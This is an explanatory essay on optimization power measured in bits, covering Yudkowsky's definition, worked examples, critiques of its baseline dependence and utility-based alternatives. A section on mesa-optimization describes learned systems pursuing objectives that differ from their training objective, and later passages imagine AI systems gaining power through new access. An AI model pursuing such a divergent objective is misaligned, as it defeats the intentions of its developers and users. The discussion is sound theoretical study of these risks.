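# Optimization power measured in bits, and what it can say about AI risk

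## What is optimization power, and why would anyone measure it?

Optimization power is a proposed measure of how strongly a process steers the world toward outcomes that rank high by some standard. The process may be a person, a chess program, a company or natural selection. Optimization power is expressed in bits, and the number is higher when the outcome would have been less likely without the process. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, described the measure in two 2008 blog posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. People who study the risks of advanced AI have since used, amended and criticised it.

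Yudkowsky's first illustration is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms would make a vehicle of any kind, and most rearrangements of the car's parts would make a worse one. The engineers therefore had to find an arrangement from a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Better cars are possible, so the Corolla is not optimal, but designing it took a great deal of optimization.

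People were first drawn to the measure because it let them avoid the word "intelligence". Altair (2012), in *Mathematical measures of optimization power*, complained that people treat intelligence as mysterious or picture it as human, and proposed talking instead about processes that select some futures out of the possible ones. Information theory also offered a precedent, since "information" was a loose term until Claude Shannon founded the field in 1948 and gave engineers a way to measure it in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) begins by asking whether the same could be done for optimization.

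### The definition

An outcome is one way that things could turn out, such as a final position on a chessboard. A preference ordering ranks the outcomes from worse to better, without measuring how much better one is than another. The baseline distribution gives the probability of every outcome if the optimizing process were absent. Writers disagree about what "absent" should mean for an AI system or for evolution, though the meaning is clear for a fair die. Each halving of probability adds 1 bit, so a one-in-two result is worth 1 bit and a one-in-four result is worth 2.

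With these, Yudkowsky's definition is short:

OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y), summed over every outcome y that ranks at least as high as x

Here x is the outcome the process achieved and p(y) is the baseline probability of y. The score is the number of times one must halve a probability of 1 to get down to the total baseline probability of all outcomes ranked at least as high as x. *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (Hubinger, 2020) restates the formula for actions instead of outcomes and likewise describes the score as the number of times one must cut the space in half to reach an action that good.

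Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and the baseline makes them equally likely.

| Achieved outcome | Outcomes at least as good | Baseline probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Second best | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Third best | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| Fourth best (fifth from the bottom) | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Fifth best | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| Sixth best | 6 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| Seventh best | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
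| Worst | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Moving from the second-best outcome to the best adds one bit, while moving from the worst to the second-worst adds only about a fifth of a bit. A random pick from the eight outcomes scores about 1.1 bits on average, so a score of that size is no sign that anything was steering the result.

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. A process that hits a one-in-a-million target has exerted about 20 bits of optimization power. Most real achievements are far less likely than that to happen by chance. Yudkowsky's example is a play as good as Shakespeare's, which nobody would get from a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book.

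The score means nothing until someone fixes the ranking of outcomes. Any particular sequence of thirty coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, and anyone could claim afterwards that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky guards against this with a form of Occam's razor: anyone who proposes such a mind must count the bits needed to describe its preferences. If that description takes thirty bits and saves thirty bits in describing the flips, there is no net saving unless the same preferences also predict further events.

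He also reads the score as how surprised an observer should be by the outcome if no optimizer were present. On this reading, a highly optimized result is strong evidence for an optimizer. One commenter on the post objected that if every optimizer that might plausibly be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is sound, because evidence depends on comparing how probable the result is under two hypotheses, and the score covers only one.

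### How bits add up

Bits from independent tasks add. If two copies of the eight-outcome problem do not influence each other, the baseline chance of the best outcome in both is 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64, which is 6 bits, or 3 + 3. Shannon likewise required that the information content of two independent events be the sum of their contents (*Optimisation Measures: Desiderata, Impossibility, Proposals*, 2023).

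The sum is exact only if a pair of results counts as "at least as good" when it is at least as good on each task separately. Second best on both tasks then scores 2 + 2 = 4 bits, because 4 of the 64 possible pairs qualify. If we instead rank pairs by adding up the two positions, so that a best result can make up for a third best, two more pairs qualify and the score drops to about 3.4 bits.

Another commenter used a puzzle-solving machine to show a problem with adding up bits across runs. If the machine always finds the best of eight states, it scores 3 bits after one run and 6 after two, even though it is no stronger. The total therefore measures how much optimization took place, and comparing two machines requires a score per task.

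Random search shows how much trial and error a bit represents. In a procedure AI researchers call best-of-n, you draw n outcomes from the baseline and keep the one that ranks highest. If there are no ties, the share of the baseline that ranks at or above the winner averages 1/(n + 1). For 1,024 draws that is 1/1,025, which corresponds to almost exactly 10 bits, although luck will move single runs about one bit in either direction. Each further bit doubles the number of draws needed, so 20 bits takes about a million draws and 40 bits about a trillion.

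A process that reaches an outcome with one well-aimed plan gets the same score as one that reaches it with a million blind tries. Yudkowsky's measure does not count the resources a process uses, but his definition of intelligence does: optimization that is efficient and works across many domains. He therefore calls evolution stupid by human standards, because although it produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, it took billions of years and a planet's worth of organisms to do so.

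### Utility functions, policies and KL divergence

A preference ordering is enough to score an outcome that has already happened, but not to choose between risky options. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave an example with five outcomes ranked A < B < C < D < E. One option gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the other gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ordering alone doesn't determine which option is better.

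A utility function settles which option is better. It assigns each outcome a number, and the gaps between the numbers represent how much better one outcome is than another. The expected utility of an option is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If A to E have utilities 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, the first option has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4 and the second has 0.6 × 5 = 3. If E's utility is 3.5 instead, the second option's expected utility falls to 2.1 and the first option becomes better, even though the ranking of the five outcomes hasn't changed.

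Utility has no natural zero or unit, much like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Doubling every utility, or adding ten to each, leaves every choice unchanged. Only ratios between differences in utility are meaningful, so a measure of optimization that uses utilities can't depend on which zero and unit are chosen.

A policy is a rule that gives a system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every situation. A thermostat's policy fits on one line, while a chess program's covers more positions than anyone could list. Because the world is uncertain, one plan or policy can lead to many outcomes. To measure optimization over plans rather than outcomes, Yudkowsky therefore uses a utility function instead of a preference ordering, and measures what fraction of all possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen plan's.

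Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, involves no goal at all. It measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution P and a baseline Q,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ (P(y)/Q(y)), summed over all outcomes y

If the baseline is a fair coin and someone weights it to land heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. Using the natural logarithm instead gives about 0.37 nats. A coin weighted 90% toward tails gives the same result, because the formula doesn't include which side anyone wanted. A coin that always lands heads diverges from the baseline by 1 bit, the maximum possible with this baseline. The order of the two distributions matters, so the divergence of the fair coin from the 90% coin is different, at about 0.74 bits.

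KL divergence and optimization power differ in the eight-outcome problem. A process that guarantees the second-best outcome and one that guarantees the worst both move the distribution by 3 bits of KL divergence, but the first has 2 bits of optimization power and the second has none.

### Systems that training produces

Programmers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line. They choose an objective and run a procedure, usually gradient descent, that adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until the network scores well. This procedure is an optimizer because it searches through possible networks, and the network it finds may be an optimizer too. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the training process the base optimizer, and uses the term mesa-optimizer for a learned system that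 searches through possible actions or plans for those that serve an objective (*mesa* is Greek for "below", as a counterpart to *meta*).

The objective inside a mesa-optimizer is whatever happened to produce good scores in training, so it can differ from the one the programmers wrote down. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things do equally well there. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first would go to the doors and the second to the red objects. Inner alignment is the match between the objective a learned system pursues and the objective it was trained on. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet humans often decide to have no children, a loose parallel that the paper presents only as an analogy.

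Inner alignment is not enough if the training objective poorly captures what people want. The training objective is usually a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for the real aim. For example, a video site may train its recommendation system on minutes watched because it cannot directly measure whether viewers are glad they watched. Hubinger and colleagues call the match between the training objective and the programmers' intention outer alignment.

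### A question of degree

Hubinger and colleagues call a learned system a mesa-optimizer if it runs an internal search for things that score well on an objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does no searching, so the optimizer is the person who designed the cap. On this view a system either runs such a search or does not, and its behaviour alone cannot show which.

The test is hard to apply. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a part of the same work, concedes that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that it would be difficult to tell whether a given neural network is one because neural networks are so hard to interpret. Hubinger said again on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously difficult to define.

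*Clarifying mesa-optimization* goes further and argues against expecting a sharp line at all. Its main example is a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to search through possible continuations and relies on habits shaped by years of slower search. The post argues that neural networks probably work in much the same way, using a messy stack of shortcuts that approximate search to varying degrees and improve gradually from one model to the next. It cites AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search. With the search switched off, the network still had a rating of 3,055, which the post puts above the best human players. Knowing only whether the network was searching would therefore tell you little about how well it plays.

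Optimization power suits this way of thinking because it scores results and makes no assumption about the mechanism. But it would also give a bottle cap a score in bits, since the cap steers water rather effectively compared with an open bottle. Yudkowsky's answer is that describing something as an optimizer is useful only where it predicts better than a simpler description. If a coin always lands heads, adding that it wants to land heads doesn't improve the prediction. The description does help with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because an observer can predict that it will win long before predicting how. This test helps us decide when to use the measure, but it doesn't restore the distinction that Hubinger and colleagues care about, and a score in bits can't show whether the steering took place during training or in the trained system.

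Yudkowsky grants that exact scores are out of reach for most real problems, but he defends the measure as a standard to approximate, much as exact probability theory is a standard for practical statistics. He wants such a standard in discussions of AI because, if a machine's actions kill everyone, it makes no difference whether philosophers would have called it intelligent. A machine with only a very weak ability to steer the future can do little harm or good.

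The second half of that argument would make a low score reassuring. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected with the example of a machine whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads the next time someone flips it. That would happen by chance about half the time, so the machine can never score more than 1 bit. It gets the same score if it vaporizes the coin and then encloses a star to power an endless check that the coin is gone. The example raises the question of whether danger rises and falls with the score.

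## What does the number of bits depend on?

The machine whose goal is to keep a coin from landing heads can score at most 1 bit because of the coin, whatever the machine's abilities. Every score depends in this way on the chosen list of outcomes and baseline, and different choices can give very different numbers for the same behaviour.

### The size of the outcome space

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, showed this in 2012 with the example of a printer. An agent has to print a whole number, zero or higher, and prefers smaller numbers, so it prints 0. If the printer allows up to ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible numbers. If each would be equally likely without the agent, printing 0 scores log₂ 10¹⁰, or about 33 bits. If the printer allows up to twenty digits, it scores about 66 bits. The task is just as easy and the answer is the same, but there are more worse numbers the agent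 could have printed.

The doubling depends on all numbers being equally likely. If the printer would never produce more than ten digits without the agent, the score stays at 33 bits even when the limit is twenty. If an idle printer always prints 0, the agent scores nothing. The size of the outcome space therefore affects the score only through the probabilities that the baseline distribution gives to the outcomes.

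A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made the same point with a more extreme list of outcomes. In one outcome the laws of physics continue to hold, and in each of the others they break in a different way. If the list has a million equally weighted outcomes, anything that prefers the laws of physics to hold gets about 20 bits for an ordinary day. The commenter concluded that any sensible measure has to use the probabilities of what would have happened anyway, which makes the score zero in this case.

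### High scores on easy tasks

Even with a sensible baseline, a high score doesn't show that a task was hard. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued in a comment on *Optimization* that a tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to hit if the space has a simple structure, such as a smooth slope to the best point. A larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to hit without such structure.

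A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks that both require an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two outputs qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, and a few lines of code are enough. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Many more outputs qualify, so success scores fewer bits, although most programmers would find this task much harder.

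Tasks of very different difficulty can also have the same score. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a discussion that Armstrong started in 2012, one participant compared subtraction with a logic puzzle. The subtraction task is to find the number y for which x + y = z. The puzzle is to make a long logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. If each task has 2³⁰⁰ possible answers and only one is correct, solving either scores 300 bits. Any computer can do the subtraction instantly, but nobody knows a method that solves every such formula in a reasonable time.

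Yudkowsky answered Legg by separating three things: how difficult a problem feels, how much optimization power its solution takes, and how much intelligence the solver uses. Difficulty depends on the solver. The equal-digits task feels easy to people because they see at once that a short program will solve it. If they could only submit random outputs and learn whether each one passed, they would find the song first.

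Yudkowsky also suggested how a baseline could reflect difficulty. It could give more weight to solutions that a searcher would try early, such as the most likely places to look for lost keys. Obvious solutions would then score few bits. But he warned that whoever sets the weights puts their own intelligence into the problem. He thinks people do something similar when they judge machines, because they give no credit for anything a human finds obvious. In 2008 he offered this as one reason people said AI had made no progress, even though programs were doing far better than chance.

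Legg was not persuaded, because Yudkowsky had introduced the score to measure the power of a mind, and a very simple algorithm on modest hardware can get an enormous score on the right problem. Yudkowsky's distinction explains why this happens, but in drawing it he also concedes that a score on one problem is weak evidence of how capable the system is. Yudkowsky added that he would only call something an optimization process if it reached the same goal from different starting points and under different conditions. That requirement excludes some trivial cases, but a program that prints 0 on any printer still meets it.

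### Wealth, resources and luck

Optimization power measures what a system achieves in its actual circumstances. Armstrong remarked that an "idiot king" has more of it than a "brilliant peasant" because other people carry out the king's wishes. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the economist Robin Hanson asked how the measure differs from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. One reader replied that wealth is a way to outsource intelligence, since someone who buys a phone is using the work of the engineers who designed it.

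That reply doesn't cover every case. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve things Einstein could not, by choosing actions that would never occur to Einstein, yet nobody would call him more intelligent. Yudkowsky, who reserves "intelligence" for efficient optimization, suggested dividing the score by the resources used, which would lower a rich man's score.

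To divide by resources, we have to decide what counts as a resource and what counts as part of the system. One reader of *Optimization* imagined two identical computers running the same software underground on the Moon, only one of which has enough energy nearby to work its way out. Unless we count the energy as part of the system, which makes the two systems different, identical systems can have different scores. The same reader pointed out that inventors depend on the society around them. Yudkowsky replied that he prefers to speak of "optimization processes" rather than optimizers. For example, building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science.

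Armstrong took a similar position in *How to measure optimisation power*. He scored the agent, its code, its hardware and its available power together, and said that an algorithm on its own has no score. He was answering a critic who complained that exhaustive search, which tries every possibility, would get the maximum score. If the problem is large enough, a program that tests a million random candidates per second and keeps the best would reach about 29 bits in ten minutes and 48 bits in ten years. The critic took such differences to mean that the measure is not well defined. On Armstrong's view, the program given ten years is a different system from the program given ten minutes.

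The score also depends on the system's goal. Armstrong compared a system whose goal is to write a brilliant sonnet with an otherwise identical system whose goal is to write one while in the Andromeda galaxy. The second system can't reach the galaxy, so it scores lower, although it is plausibly more dangerous. He considered measuring how well a system does when humans try to stop it, but a powerful system with an almost unachievable goal would still score low. He wondered whether the difference between a system's scores with and without opposition might be a better measure of power.

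Luck affects the score too. Someone who wins a lottery with a one-in-ten-million chance scores about 23 bits, even if buying the ticket was a bad bet. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* proposed averaging the score over all the outcomes the system might have reached, weighted by their probability. The lottery player's average is then close to zero. But calculating this average requires knowing how the system usually performs, which a few observations may not reveal. Suppose a machine works on the eight-outcome problem three times and gets the second-best outcome twice and the best once. It scores 7 bits in total, or about 2.3 per attempt. If it actually finds the best outcome 99.99% of the time, its true average is almost 3 bits and the sample was very unlucky.

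### Repeated play

A chess program's total grows with every game it wins, just as the puzzle-solving machine's total grew with every run. If the baseline is a weak player who would win one game in 1,024 against the same opponents, each win by the program counts as 10 bits, and a hundred wins total 1,000 bits.

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov had to exert himself in every game, while Deep Blue's programmers made one large effort to build the machine and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. Yudkowsky argued that we should compare Kasparov with Deep Blue, because both choose moves, and the programmers with natural selection, because both produced a chess player.

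The total number of bits depends on which repetitions count as separate achievements. The commenter who proposed averaging thought that if a person plays a hundred games during their life, it is reasonable to count them all, because each game is a separate part of the world that they have steered. But if someone copied that person's brain and ran it a hundred times in the same simulated world, the commenter thought it would be strange to multiply the score by a hundred.

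### Matching the worlds with and without the system

Armstrong pointed out a difficulty in comparing a world that contains the system with a baseline that doesn't. An outcome is a final state of the world, which includes whether the system is in it, so a tidy room with a cleaning robot and a tidy room without one are, strictly speaking, different outcomes. To say that the robot produced an outcome that would otherwise have been rare, we have to treat the two rooms as the same.

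That requires what physicists call coarse-graining, which means ignoring some details and grouping together the states that are otherwise alike. In the case of a cleaning robot, it is easy to choose which details to ignore, because the owner cares about the floor and not about who cleaned it. The choice is much harder for a government or a very capable AI system, whose presence would change almost everything. Armstrong added that some of the matched worlds could not exist. If the system always prevents bad outcomes, no possible world contains both the system and a bad outcome.

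One reader suggested scoring the system's outputs instead of final states of the world, as Hubinger's version for actions does. This avoids having to match worlds with and without the system, but we still need a baseline over outputs. The number of bits can depend heavily on that baseline, as in the printer example, where the printed number is an output.

### Forgetting the agent

Abram Demski, who studies the theory of agents, raised another problem in *Meaning and Agency* (2023). He used an example of Yudkowsky's in which a friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive even though you can't predict any of the turns. To measure the friend's optimization, we might use a car that turns at random at every junction as the baseline. If such a car would reach the airport in time once in a thousand trips, the friend scores about 10 bits.

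The 10 bits come from comparing the friend with a random car, but you actually think you will almost certainly arrive, whichever turns the friend takes. If you put that probability at 99%, the friend scores about 0.01 bits. To get 10 bits, you have to forget that the friend is trying to reach the airport but remember everything else, such as the streets and how cars work. Demski accepts that what to forget is often clear in practice, but he suspects that a general procedure would need to detect agents to work it out. If so, we can use the measure to confirm that something is an agent, but not to find agents in the first place.

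Demski proposed a test that uses the observer's honest beliefs and doesn't require imagining a world without the agent being judged. Suppose Alice wants to know whether Bob is choosing well for some goal. She imagines pursuing that goal herself and having just learned which action Bob chose. If she would then choose the same action, whatever it was, she "endorses" Bob as optimizing for that goal.

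The test gives a yes or no rather than a number of bits. Demski suggested comparing agents by asking whose choice Alice would follow after hearing both. A commenter showed that these comparisons don't always produce a ranking. Suppose the aim is to guess a hidden coin flip. Bob is wrong a quarter of the time, Carol is wrong one time in a hundred, and Dave raises a flag exactly when Carol is wrong. Alice would follow Carol over Bob, and Bob over Dave, whose flag alone tells her nothing about the coin. But she wouldn't always follow Carol over Dave, because when Dave raises his flag she should guess the opposite of Carol.

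Another commenter asked whether the test would fail to recognize a chess player weaker than Alice. A third made a similar objection about children, who are clearly agents even though adults do most things better. Demski replied that such agents could be judged from a more limited point of view, with less information or less time to think. The result then depends on the chosen point of view, much as it depended on the choice of baseline.

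The same commenter who brought up children defended Yudkowsky's baseline. People often judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would have done in the same situation, and these judgements are meaningful. Demski agreed, but he remained sceptical that there is a satisfying mathematical version. We don't need one for many practical purposes, but we do if we want a program to search an unfamiliar system for signs of optimization, because the program would have no common sense about what to remove.

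### Does the score describe the world or the observer?

In 2023, commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* debated whether optimization power is a property of the system at all. Garrett Baker objected that learning more about how an agent works should not make its behaviour less optimized. Yet if the score measures surprise, it seems that someone who understands the agent completely would always give it zero, because nothing it did would surprise them.

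A reply on the same page gives the example of a tidying robot. The owner believes the room would have a 1/2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits by tidying it. Learning exactly how the robot works doesn't change the score, because the 1/2,048 is the probability of a tidy room when no robot is present. If the owner became more certain that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot, the score would rise. The example answers Baker's objection as he first put it.

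The critics' deeper worry was that a world without the robot exists only in somebody's mind. One of them said that the score, unlike an object's length, seems to be a property of the observer's model of the world. The same critic illustrated the problem of choosing a baseline with tacos, which are easy to get in Berkeley, California, and hard to get in a desert. A good baseline would make a taco less probable in the desert, so that getting one there scores higher. But to set those probabilities, we have to know what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what we wanted to measure.

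The robot's defender answered that we can run a controlled experiment instead of imagining what would happen without the robot. We make the room untidy in the same way twice, and record what happens with the robot and without it. The difference between the results is a fact about the world, which observers can check even if they disagree about robots. Someone still has to choose the comparison, because an empty room and a room with a human cleaner would give different scores, but after that the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

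Experiments can measure only fairly small scores. Estimating a baseline probability of 1/2,048 would take thousands of trials without the robot, and estimating one that corresponds to 40 bits would take more than a trillion. Nobody can rerun the history of life without natural selection, or the world economy without a particular AI system. For large scores and unique events, the baseline must come from a model, and the score is only as accurate as that model. Another participant hopes to remove the observer by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of a state. He said he was still working on the mathematics.

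### Comparisons that survive

Yudkowsky described the measure from the start as relative to a prior, a baseline chosen in advance, so we should not expect a system to have a single score that holds for every description of its task. Comparisons within one setup can still be informative. Suppose one agent using the printer prints 0 and another prints 7. Eight numbers are at least as good as 7, so with ten digits the second agent scores 30.2 bits and the first 33.2. With twenty digits they score 63.4 and 66.4. The gap is 3 bits in both cases because allowing more digits adds only worse outcomes and makes every number from 0 to 7 less likely by the same factor.

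The ratio between two agents' scores depends on the number of digits. The first agent scores 10% more than the second with ten digits and about 5% more with twenty, so it makes no sense to say that one system is a certain percentage more powerful than another. Comparisons between systems with different goals are also unreliable. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two identical agents, one with an easy task and the other with an impossible one. Either they count as equally good because they are identical, or the first counts as better because it succeeds. He concluded that we should only compare agents with the same utility function. There may also be no universal scale like Shannon's, since *Optimisation Measures* found that the properties it lists as desirable for such a scale can't all hold at once.

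Fixing the setup also doesn't answer Legg, because two systems that solve the same easy problem get the same high score even if only one could solve a hard one.

The measure's dependence on wealth and resources may be an advantage for assessing danger, since a foolish king is usually better able to start a war than a brilliant peasant. Armstrong defended the measure on this ground because he wanted to know how powerful a system actually is, not how powerful it could be elsewhere. This is a good answer to Hanson if the question is how much harm a system can do in its present position.

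A system's score can change with its position in the world. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described a vastly intelligent AI on a disk with sensors and a power supply but no internet connection, robot arm or contact with people. It can't change what would have happened anyway, so it has no optimization power. If someone connects it to the internet, its score could rise enormously although nothing inside it has changed. The village idiot became powerful in the same way when he learned a password. A low score is therefore reassuring only while the system's access to the world stays the same.

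## Can the measure count how much better an outcome is?

Yudkowsky's score depends on the ranking of outcomes and ignores how much better one is than another. Armstrong illustrated this with eight equally likely outcomes, numbered 0 to 7, whose utilities equal their numbers. A system with an even chance of reaching outcome 4 (1 bit) or outcome 7 (3 bits) averages 2 bits, the same as a system that always reaches outcome 6, although its average utility is 5.5 rather than 6.

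If we raise the utility of outcome 7 to ten trillion, it still scores 3 bits because it was already the best outcome, and the gamble still ties with outcome 6 at 2 bits. But the gamble is now worth about five trillion, while outcome 6 is worth 6. If we then raise outcome 6 to ten trillion minus one, the two still tie, although outcome 6 is worth about twice as much as the gamble.

*Mathematical measures of optimization power* describes a similar loss. Suppose two systems reach equally good outcomes, and the same share of the baseline is better than each outcome. The first system missed only slightly better outcomes, while the second missed enormously better ones. The second seems less impressive, but both get the same score.

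### A choice that the ranking gets backwards

A smaller example from *Optimisation Measures* is useful for comparing the proposed repairs. Three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, so doing nothing has an expected utility of 7/3, or about 2.33. Action A always produces the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3. Action B produces the worst or the best outcome with equal chance, so its expected utility is 2. Anyone with these utilities would prefer A to doing nothing, and doing nothing to B.

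Yudkowsky's score is 0 bits for the worst outcome, log₂(3/2) = 0.58 for the middle one and log₂ 3 = 1.58 for the best. Action A therefore scores 0.58 bits, action B averages 0.79 and doing nothing averages 0.72, which is the reverse of the correct ranking. Averaging bits over uncertain outcomes in effect treats the bits as utilities, but the middle outcome is three quarters of the way from worst to best in utility and only about 37% of the way in bits.

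The version for plans in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* avoids this error because it compares expected utilities. Suppose the possible plans are all the ways of dividing probability among the three outcomes, with equal weight on each division. A quarter of these plans do at least as well as A, so A scores 2 bits. Doing nothing scores 0.87 and B scores 0.58, which is the right order. However, someone has to choose the weights on the plans, and doing nothing gets a positive score. Armstrong also pointed out that the plan guaranteeing the best outcome scores infinitely many bits, because it is only one of infinitely many plans and so has a zero share of the total.

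### Putting utilities into the formula

In 2012, Altair tried to define optimization power by how fast expected utility rises. He wanted the score to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted a constant score to mean that expected utility grows exponentially, because he thought optimizers naturally use their gains to make further gains.

Let E be expected utility and E′ its rate of change. E′ alone has the right sign, but a constant E′ gives steady growth instead of exponential growth. The ratio E′/E gives exponential growth, but it is positive when expected utility is negative and falling. Altair therefore settled tentatively on

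OP = E′ / |E|

For a single action, *Optimisation Measures* translates this into the gain in expected utility divided by the absolute value of the baseline's expected utility. Action A gets (3 − 7/3) ÷ 7/3 = 0.29 and action B gets −0.14, so the signs are right. But the sizes of the scores depend on where we set the zero of utility. If we add 10 to every utility, A's score falls to 0.05, and if we subtract 2, it rises to 2. If the baseline's expected utility is zero, the score is undefined.

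Altair was uneasy about the absolute value and about what happens at zero. He suggested that utility might have a natural zero, which standard utility theory lacks, at the position of an optimizer that has no resources and so can't do anything. One commenter preferred the plain rate of change and argued that utility should grow exponentially only if optimization power is growing too. Another suggested dividing by the standard deviation of the expected utilities of the available options, so that the result doesn't depend on the choice of zero or unit.

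*Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes a different repair that keeps the form of Yudkowsky's definition. It replaces the share of baseline probability with the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, counting utility upward from the worst outcome:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − w) over outcomes y at least as good as x ÷ Σ p(y)(u(y) − w) over all outcomes ]

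Here u(y) is the utility of outcome y, and w is the utility of the worst outcome. In the example, the middle and best outcomes contribute all the utility, in the ratio 3 to 4. The middle outcome therefore scores 0 bits, the same as the worst, and the best scores log₂(7/4) ≈ 0.81 bits. Action A scores 0 and action B scores 0.40, so this repair also ranks B higher.

Another defect is that the score depends on outcomes that can't happen. If someone adds an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 to the list, A's score rises from 0 to 0.58 and B's from 0.40 to 0.79. As the impossible outcome gets worse, the differences between the real outcomes matter less, and the score approaches Yudkowsky's. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* is therefore wrong that such an addition can make the score as low as one likes, but right that the measure is fragile.

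John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, connected utility with description length. An efficient code uses shorter strings for states that are more likely under a probability model q, with −log₂ q(x) bits for state x. For example, if the model gives a high probability to there being a house on a certain plot, a finished house has a short description and a pile of lumber has a long one. Builders who turn the lumber into a house therefore shorten the description.

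Any utility function gives us such a code if we set

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Σ 2^u(y), summed over all outcomes y

With utilities 0, 3 and 4, the probabilities are 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64, and the descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The average length is 2.31 bits for doing nothing, 1.64 for A and 2.64 for B. Compared with doing nothing, A saves 0.67 bits and B adds 0.33. These amounts equal the gain in expected utility from A and the loss from B, because −log₂ q(x) is −u(x) plus a constant.

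Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as minimizing the expected length of the description. But the number of bits depends on the scale of the utilities, which is arbitrary. If we double the utilities to 0, 6 and 8, everyone still makes the same choices, yet A now saves 1.33 bits. A commenter suspected that real systems are only more likely to choose better options, and that this tendency is stronger when the differences in utility are larger. The scale would then mean something, because it would affect their choices. Someone replied by asking how anyone would find the right scale.

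### Six conditions and what satisfies them

*Optimisation Measures* approaches the problem from the other end, by listing what a good measure should do and asking which formulas are left. Let p be the baseline distribution, a and b the distributions that two actions produce, u the utility function, and E(a) the expected utility of a. The measure OP(p, a, u) should satisfy six conditions:

1. Continuity: a tiny change in p, a or u never makes the score jump.
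2. Invariance under positive scaling: OP(p, a, αu) = OP(p, a, u) for every α > 0.
3. Invariance under translation: OP(p, a, u + β) = OP(p, a, u) for every number β.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: OP(p, a, u) = 0 whenever E(a) = E(p).
5. Strict monotonicity: OP(p, a, u) > OP(p, b, u) whenever E(a) > E(b).
6. Convex-linearity: OP(p, λa + (1 − λ)b, u) = λ OP(p, a, u) + (1 − λ) OP(p, b, u) for every λ from 0 to 1.

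Conditions 2 and 3 make the score independent of utility's arbitrary unit and zero. Conditions 4 and 5 together make the score positive for actions that raise expected utility and negative for actions that lower it. Under condition 6, the score of an action is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. Entropy in Shannon's theory is likewise the average information content of the possible messages.

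Yudkowsky's score fails three of the six conditions. Action B scores higher than A, which violates condition 5, and doing nothing scores 0.72, which violates condition 4. The score also makes a jump that condition 1 forbids. As the utility of the worst outcome rises from 0 towards 3, action A keeps its 0.58 bits until the two outcomes tie, then drops to 0 bits.

A seventh, informal condition is that the measure be interesting and not weird. A measure is weird if an impossible outcome can change it, as happens with the utility-weighted repair. It is interesting if it could lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about expected utility directly.

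The main result is that a measure satisfies all six formal conditions exactly when it has the form

OP(p, a, u) = c × (E(a) − E(p))

where c is a positive number that can depend on p and u but not on the action. In other words, the measure is the gain in expected utility in some choice of units.

Any distribution over a finite list of outcomes is a mixture of certainties, so by condition 6 the score of an action must be an average of fixed numbers f(x), one for each outcome, weighted by the action's probabilities. By condition 5, f ranks all distributions in the same order as u. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that two utility functions that give the same ranking can differ only in unit and zero, so f(x) = c·u(x) + d with c > 0. By condition 4, the baseline must score zero, which gives d = −c·E(p) and hence the formula. Conditions 2 and 3 require c to halve when all utilities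 double and to stay the same when we add a constant to them. Condition 1 requires c to vary without jumps. Conversely, we can check directly that any formula of this kind satisfies all six conditions.

The result has to exclude any utility function that gives every outcome the same number, because the conditions contradict each other there. By condition 2, shrinking a utility function towards zero doesn't change its score. By condition 4, the score must be zero once all the utilities are equal. Continuity would then force every score to be zero.

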